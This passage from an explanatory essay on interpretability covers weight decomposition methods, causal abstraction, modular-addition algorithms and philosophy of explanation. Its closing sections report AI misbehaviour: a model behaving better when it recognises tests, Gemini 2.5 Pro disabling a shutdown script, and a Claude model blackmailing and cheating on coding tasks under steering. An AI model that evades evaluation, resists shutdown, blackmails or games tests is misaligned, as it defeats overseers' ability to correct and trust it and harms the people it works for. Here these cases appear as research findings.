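Feature splitting seems to be much less of a problem for VPD than for transcoders. When the number of available pieces varied from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter definition of "alive"), while the number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. In the smaller transcoder dictionary, 57% of features had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's pieces.

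The 2.7% is less impressive than it looks, because VPD's pieces often have no close match in another run. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a piece and its best match was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. VPD therefore finds a stable number of pieces but not a unique set. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally faithful sets may exist.

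### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Attention heads are convenient units, but a network can spread one behaviour over several of them. VPD can detect this because it splits the attention matrices for all the heads in a layer together. For any one head, the score that determines how much a position with activation $x$ attends to an earlier one with activation $y$ becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

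$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,(u_c \cdot R\,u_{c'})\,(v_{c'} \cdot y)$$

Here $c$ is a piece of the query matrix, which is applied to the attending position, and $c'$ is a piece of the key matrix, which is applied to the position it may attend to. $R$ depends on the distance between the positions. The weights fix the middle factor, while the outer two depend on the text.

In layer 1, counting from 0, a single pair of pieces makes several heads attend to the previous token, including one that a researcher might call *the* previous-token head because it attends mostly to that token. Both pieces are necessary at nearly every position (96.7% and 99.8% of tokens). Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown the pattern. The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, which helps heads attend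 to earlier boundaries in the text. One head therefore takes part in several behaviours, which it shares with other heads.

Another query piece is strongly active on most forms of "to be" and on verbs like "seem" and "appear", but it usually matters only when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". A query piece affects attention only if a matching key piece is active earlier in the text, and in this case one key piece responds to "it" and another mainly to "there". Together they form a crude detector that sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query piece's activations alone would not have revealed its role, which depends on the key pieces it works with.

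### The princess and her crown

The researchers also traced circuits through the whole model. After "The princess lost", it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the pieces needed for this prediction, once with the adversary and once without:

| Search | Pieces found | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability under adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
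| Without adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two pathways. One uses the attention in layer 3 to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns that could follow it. Both pathways also appear in the larger circuit. Ablating one piece of the first pathway in the full model changes the top prediction to "his".

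When the researchers repeated the search on "The prince lost", they again found six pieces without the adversary. The pieces that carry information from "prince" are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. These six pieces predict "his" when given the princess prompt. The model therefore seems to predict a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

The six pieces are easy to understand and give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, but they leave out the parts of the model that suppress other predictions. The adversarial test can make the omitted parts seem more important than they are, because an adversary may combine many small effects that would never occur together in normal use. The test shows that the six pieces are not the whole computation, but it doesn't measure how much each of the other 144 contributes. The researchers did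 not try to interpret the complete circuit.

### Editing by hand

If a piece of a network's weights has a clear function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

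The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. With only ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer on both. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had pieces devoted to them. The edit shows that the piece does what its label describes, but not that VPD is the best way to edit a model.

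A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, tried training only selected pieces of the same model. Results improved when the author trained just the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, report a more demanding edit. Their version of VPD splits only the weights that matter for chosen inputs into pieces, and keeps the rest of each original matrix as one large leftover matrix. They applied it to a 12-layer model that completes the Python phrases "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They swapped the write directions within two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. The model then completed the numpy phrase with "pd" and the pandas phrase with "np", and its predictions on most other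 text hardly changed. They tried only these two pairs, which they had chosen in advance, so the result isn't the best of many attempts.

They also tested whether separate explanations combine. In the four-layer model, they split the weights for each phrase separately and then for both together. Of the 77 pieces in the joint version, 69 closely matched a piece from one or both of the separate versions. This fits the argument about combining explanations, though the two phrases are short and nearly identical. In a broader test, they extracted 1,638 pieces that the model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages. A model made of these pieces alone behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on every other kind of text they tried. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that if a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the method may find only one and leave the other in the leftover matrix.

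### How much of the model the pieces explain

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well their four-layer model predicts text when they keep different pieces and leave out $\Delta$. The last column shows how much of its original training the model would have needed to reach the same loss:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
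| Unneeded pieces removed at random, fully or partly | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Late training improves the loss very slowly, so these small differences in loss correspond to a lot of training. Measured this way, the roughly 205 pieces that VPD selects at each position account for a model early in training, not the finished one. The gap includes whatever the model learned last, which may be the hardest behaviour to explain.

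Adversarial removal, which searches for the worst combination of pieces to remove, does more damage. The divergence between the original and altered outputs (0 if identical) was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. At 320 steps, the altered model gives almost no probability to the tokens that were likely under the original. Some combinations of pieces labelled unneeded are therefore essential, and explanations that rely on those labels may not combine as intended.

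The circuits are also incomplete as explanations. An attribution graph doesn't specify the function that connects one piece to another, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore haven't yet explained the model's computation. That would require describing how the pieces interact in the nonlinear steps, which they have only begun to study.

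A reader discussing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum worried that its method, VPD, depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens. A mechanism for deception, for example, might be active almost all the time. VPD can find mechanisms that are nearly always needed, such as those for attending to previous tokens, but its penalties discourage them.

### Tying weights to features

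A weight matrix can be split in many ways, and the weights don't determine which way is right. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) use activations to choose. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a set of weight pieces together. Each SAE feature also acts as the switch for one piece:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c, \qquad g_c = 1 \text{ if feature } c \text{ is active, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

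The features have to reconstruct the model's activations, while the pieces have to reproduce the output $\hat{y}$ of the weight matrix. Ideally, the researchers would have ablated every feature and piece to find out which affect each other. But with 36,864 of each, they would have had to test about 1.4 billion pairs, so they used the shared switch instead.

VPD learns mainly from the model's final output, but ASPD compares outputs at the matrix itself, which makes it easier to use on large models. Cao and colleagues tested it on one matrix in each of three models, including an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They also tested a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their framework. The editing score compares how much removing selected pieces changed the intended features relative to others, divided by the same ratio for random pieces:

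| Method | Intruder test, Gemma 2 2B | Intruder test, Qwen-3-8B | Editing score, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| Chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

VPD did no better than chance here, but its designers had used it to split a whole small model, not a single matrix in a large one. In ASPD, Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's requirements that the pieces sum to the original weights and that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. As a result, ASPD's training does not rule out a lookup table, and explanations of single inputs may not combine.

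They also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and looked for the indirect-object circuit. They found a piece for repeated names in one of the known duplicate-token heads and a piece for induction in a known induction head. Both feed into pieces of an S-inhibition head, which steers attention away from the repeated name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from that head largely suppressed the attention pattern. The pieces add detail to the earlier circuit, though some are still too broad. For instance, one represents "a token after a name", but the circuit needs "the token after John".

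### Are weights prior to features?

Weights have priority over activations in one clear sense, because changing the weights changes the activations, but changing an activation during a run does not change the weights. The weights also determine what the model would do on inputs that nobody has tried.

The weights are the same on every prompt, so they can't by themselves explain why a model answers "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland. The explanation has to mention the input and the activations it produces, which differ between the two runs.

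It is also less clear that the *pieces* have priority. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes VPD as a step towards explaining computation in the model's own terms. This is partly justified, because any combination of VPD's pieces is a possible set of weights for the same network, whereas a transcoder is a different kind of network. But how the weights divide into pieces depends on the data. Take a matrix that copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged:

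$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top = d_1d_1^\top + d_2d_2^\top$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the horizontal and vertical directions, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two diagonals. If every activation lies along $e_1$ or $e_2$, the first division needs one piece per input and the second needs two. If the activations lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true. A method that prefers fewer pieces would therefore split the same weights differently for different data.

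Someone who puts weights first would be wrong to reply that activations merely help researchers find the pieces, as a microscope helps biologists find cells. The activations here determine what the pieces are, whereas a microscope doesn't determine where one cell ends and the next begins. A better reply is that a mechanism always belongs to a network working on a certain kind of input, so its parts should depend on both. On that view, features and weight pieces depend on each other, because a feature matters to the computation only if some weights act on it, and a piece of the weights counts as a unit because the activations engage it separately from the rest.

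Training also makes weights depend on activations. In plain gradient descent, the change to a weight matrix after one token is

$$-\eta\,\delta\,x^\top$$

where $x$ is the activation entering the matrix, $\delta$ is the error signal at its output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is itself a rank-one piece, and its read direction is the activation. A trained matrix is its random starting values plus a very large number of such updates, so the activations of earlier versions of the network helped to form the weights that produce its activations now.

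## Explanation by algorithms and other high-level descriptions

An algorithm such as "check each pair, then compare the results" may explain a network's behaviour better than any list of its parts, such as neurons, features and weights. The neuroscientist David Marr made this case for brains in 1982, distinguishing the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that someone who could record and change every neuron in a brain would still be far from understanding thought. Interpretability researchers have almost that much access to neural networks, so they can test whether the algorithm should take priority in explanation.

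### Matching an algorithm to a network

To say that a network implements an algorithm, researchers need more than matching answers, because many algorithms give the same answers. Causal abstraction adds a requirement about interventions. Let $\tau$ translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

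$$\tau(\text{network after intervention } i) = \text{algorithm after intervention } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In words, a researcher who changes the network and then translates gets the same result as one who translates first and then makes the matching change to the algorithm.

The standard example is the hierarchical-equality task, which psychologists have used to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the objects in the first pair match, $B_2$ records the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if $B_1 = B_2$.

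Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network, with weights set by hand, that implements this algorithm. Let the four objects be $x_1, \dots, x_4$, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which add up to the difference $p = |x_1 - x_2|$. Two more do the same for the second pair and give $q = |x_3 - x_4|$. The later layers then compute

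$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

where $y = 0$ means yes and anything above 0 means no. The first two hidden units correspond to $B_1$, and the other two to $B_2$.

To test this, we can run the network on one input and replace the two units for $B_1$ with their values from a second input, the donor:

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Algorithm's answer | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
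| Original input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Match | Differ | No | 0.01 |
| Donor input (1, 0, 0, 0) | Differ | Match | No | 0.01 |
| Original with the donor's first-pair units | Differ | Differ | Yes | 0 |

The answer is no on both inputs, but under the algorithm the swap should produce a yes, and it does. Like the swap of Texas features for California ones, this is stronger evidence than an ablation.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of such swaps tested after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

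Trained networks seldom have a separate group of neurons for each variable. When researchers trained a network on the equality task, they couldn't find such groups for the two variables, but after rotating the activation space, they found that each variable corresponded to a set of directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains the rotation to make the swaps come out as the algorithm predicts, so it is unclear how much of a high score comes from the network and how much from training the rotation.

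### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, given four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
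- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

A construction shows why these conditions are enough. We label each activation with the value of $B_1$ and a serial number that identifies the input. A swap combines the donor's value of $B_1$ with the original input's serial number. If the two inputs differ in $B_1$, no real input has that combination of labels, so the map can assign it to any unused activation. We choose one that makes the network give the answer we want. The swap succeeds because we picked its result, and the same method works for any other algorithm.

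The proof only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used a network for the equality task with three layers and 16 units per layer. With rotations, the IIA for the two-variable algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find in the earlier layers. But with a more powerful map, the IIA was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

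They then tested language models from the Pythia family on the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a complex map, the IIA was 100% on untrained models of every size they tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task even when fully trained.

These models have no hidden ability to do the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and an untrained model gives the same poor answers as it would without them. The map affects the answer only when there is a swap, and it has been trained to make that answer correct. The experiments therefore go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

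Powerful maps don't always succeed in practice. For the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although further experiments suggested that a larger map would have done better. On the indirect-object task, maps trained on one set of names failed when tested on different names.

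### Which maps should count

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that if a system implements a computation whenever some mapping links the system's states to the computation's, then almost any physical object implements almost any computation. One common response was to require the mapping to preserve causal relations as well as sequences of states. The theorem shows that even this isn't enough if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

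Geiger and colleagues accept that implementation is always relative to a class of permitted maps. Their example is a circuit that solves the equality task in one step. One variable, $D_2$, computes the answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. Another variable, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing. We can relabel this circuit as the two-step algorithm by defining

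$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = 1 \text{ if } D_1 = D_2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The relabelling loses no information, and every intervention on the two-step algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit. But to set $B_1$ to 0, we have to set $D_1$ to 0 and also rewire $D_2$ so that it depends only on whether the second pair differs. This amounts to reprogramming the circuit, so it is poor evidence that the circuit was already running the two-step algorithm. A rule that allowed only rotations would exclude this relabelling.

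Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only rotations is an assumption about how networks store information. If the assumption is wrong, researchers will miss variables that the network uses. In one study, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and no rotation can separate the two. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that large pretrained language models store non-linearly. Restricting the maps is therefore reasonable for these models, but researchers might have to revise the restriction.

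Geiger and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on what we want from an explanation, above all generalisation and prediction. By this standard, a map that fails on new names does not explain how a model handles names. The standard must be strict, though, because the maps for untrained models did work on new examples with familiar names.

One could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but researchers never agreed on how to do this for probes, the classifiers that read information from activations. In experiments on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would expect if it depended on what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't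 say formally why it should favour linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

A later paper, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), shows that common interventions, including swaps, often push activations away from those the network normally produces. Some of these changes are harmless, but others activate pathways that are otherwise dormant. Requiring swapped activations to resemble natural ones would rule out the construction above, which relies on activations that no input produces.

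Even a well-chosen map from a network's states to an algorithm's variables doesn't settle which level has priority. The network's state determines the values of the variables, but many network states correspond to the same values. In that sense, the algorithm depends on the network. Any argument for giving the algorithm priority has to appeal to something else, such as how economically it describes the network.

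Geiger and colleagues describe how the algorithm lets us say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except on one input, where it treats a differing pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception written in would fit the network perfectly, but we could not call the exception a mistake, because the network would be doing exactly what the algorithm specifies. To call it a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it is less accurate.

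### Modular addition

Modular addition (on a 12-hour clock, $9 + 5 = 2$) is a useful case because researchers identified the algorithm before they understood all of its parts.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency $w$, it turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, then combines them using identities such as

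$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Each candidate answer $c$ gets a logit proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network adds these terms across five frequencies, which makes the correct answer stand out more.

This account specifies which products the network needs, but not how a layer of ReLU neurons could multiply. One could reasonably regard that as a detail of implementation. However, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks trained on the same task don't use this algorithm. They also place the numbers on circles, but instead of adding the angles they average the two points. The midpoint lies in the direction of $(a+b)/2$ or exactly opposite, and its distance from the centre is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. The network then works out the answer from the midpoint's direction, much like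 identifying a slice of pizza. The logits are proportional to

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the same as in the clock algorithm. The first factor is new and makes the network less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a 12-hour clock with one frequency, this factor is 0.87 for $2 + 4$ and 0.26 for $1 + 6$. For $3 + 9$ it is 0, because the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre, which has no direction. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are far apart on one circle may be close together on another.

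The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with attention fixed to be uniform tended to learn the pizza algorithm.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) then explained what the neurons do in pizza networks. Each neuron applies a ReLU to a cosine with its own phase $\phi$, and the output weights add up the results. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral. Writing $\theta = w(a+b)/2$ for the direction of the midpoint, and leaving out its distance from the centre, we get

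$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}(\cos(\theta - \phi))\,\cos(2\phi - wc)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the logit the network has to produce. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve, without any neuron performing a multiplication.

This history gives some support to putting algorithms first. The description "put the numbers on circles and score each answer by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$" remained a good one while researchers changed their minds about what the neurons were doing. It also shows the purpose of the neurons' sum, which would be hard to see from a list of phases and weights.

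But this description is general enough to cover both algorithms. To tell them apart, researchers had to look at how the logits vary with $a - b$ and how the network combines its inputs. Without such evidence, unrestricted maps would not distinguish them. The clock and the pizza perform the same task, so each would count as an abstraction of both kinds of network wherever the conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem hold.

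### Does the low level leave anything to explain?

A philosophical argument threatens to rule out high-level explanations altogether. Jaegwon Kim developed it in the philosophy of mind, and it applies just as well to networks:

1. The activations at a layer are enough to fix the output.
2. A high-level variable, such as "the first pair matches", isn't identical to any particular set of activations, since many different activations would do.
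3. An output doesn't normally have two separate, sufficient causes.
4. Therefore the high-level variable doesn't cause the output.

This is called the exclusion argument because the low-level cause excludes the high-level one. The best-known reply is in Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon trained to peck at red things sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's scarlet colour was enough to cause the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "It was red" is the better explanation because it includes what made a difference and nothing else. Yablo calls this proportionality.

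Woodward has defended a related idea that is easier to test. Once we fix the value of the high-level variable, further changes to the low-level details should make no difference to the effect.

We can try this on the hand-built network by letting the objects take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose that the second pair differs by $q = 1$, and vary the difference $p$ within the first pair:

| Difference $p$ | First pair | Algorithm's answer | $y$ | Network's answer |
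|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Match | No | 0.01 | No |
| 0.001 | Differ | Yes | 0.008 | **No** |
| 0.3 | Differ | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 0.7 | Differ | Yes | 0 | Yes |

If someone asks why the network answered yes in the third row, "because $p$ was 0.3" is true but too specific, since 0.7 would have given the same answer. "Because the first pair differed" is proportional. This addresses the exclusion argument, because "the pair differs" describes the same state in less detail and picks out the aspect that mattered, so it isn't a second cause competing with $p$.

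The second row shows that this defence has limits. The network gives the wrong answer whenever $p$ is above 0 but below about 0.005. In that range, knowing that the pair differs isn't enough to predict the output, so the explanation has to mention the size of $p$. Whether a high-level variable passes the test is therefore an empirical matter, and it can pass on some inputs and fail on others. Some real networks pass in part, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when Gurnee and colleagues inserted averaged character counts.

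The best level also depends on the question. The size of $p$ is a needless detail if we want to know why the answer was yes, but we need it to explain why $y$ was 0.008 in the second row and 0.01 in the first.

Proportionality can't choose the variables by itself either. The most proportional variable would be "the activations are of the kind that leads to a yes". This variable leaves out every irrelevant detail, but it explains nothing because it is defined by the result it is supposed to explain. An unrestricted map has the same fault because it defines its variable in the same way.

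### How two laboratories choose their level

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely from the bottom up. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind give several reasons why their team changed course in 2025. Superposition and self-repair make experiments on components hard to interpret. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Modern models also work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, so a complete account would have to cover more.

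The team now judges methods by whether they solve concrete problems. Classifiers built from SAE features mostly did not perform better on unfamiliar data than other classifiers, though the team had expected them to. SAEs remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

Two of the post's examples illustrate this approach to explanation. In one, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

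In the other case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

The Gemini explanation mentions no neurons, and it passed a test it could have failed. It is also proportional, because it cites only the conflict between instructions. But it doesn't compete with a circuit-level explanation, which would describe how the model weighs two instructions against each other.

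The team's reasons are mainly practical. It says it can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time, and describes it as one bet among several. Self-repair and reconstruction errors are reasons to doubt what current methods find at the lower levels, but they don't show that those levels explain less.

Critics worry that the new standard will discourage understanding. In a comment on the post by Nanda and colleagues, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps towards practical goals. A forum essay, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging interpretability methods against simpler tools that ignore a model's internals will select for methods that score well rather than methods that produce understanding. The team answers that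 a task can test understanding, for example when researchers have to discover a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, and describing models' cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

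One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its output may reveal less. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to find out why a model misbehaved, after incidents that included attacks on real computer systems.

These reasons are also practical, but the second has some bearing on explanatory priority. According to Lindsey, such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. For example, someone might ask whether a model believed it was in a simulation. A complete list of active features would not answer that question until somebody had worked out which of them, if any, amounted to the belief. The high-level description comes first here because the question is about that level, but it may not come first for other questions.

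Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) is an example of research at this higher level. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then used the model's activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. The directions responded to the meaning of a situation, not just to emotional words. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less so.

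The directions also influenced behaviour. In a scenario like the one Goel and colleagues used, an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made blackmail more common, and also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening "calm" made blackmail less common. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

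Desperation is the kind of variable a high-level explanation needs, because it affects both blackmail and cheating, which would otherwise seem unrelated. But, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, steering is weaker evidence about what happens on an ordinary run. To show that desperation is the right level of explanation, researchers would also have to apply Woodward's test by checking that a given degree of desperation has the same effect on behaviour whichever features produce it.

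Some evidence from a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, suggests that it matters which desperation feature is active, since only one of those that Goel and colleagues examined in that model led to blackmail. If the same is true of Sonnet 4.5, "the model was desperate" groups together states with different effects, and an explanation of the blackmail would have to include which of them was active.
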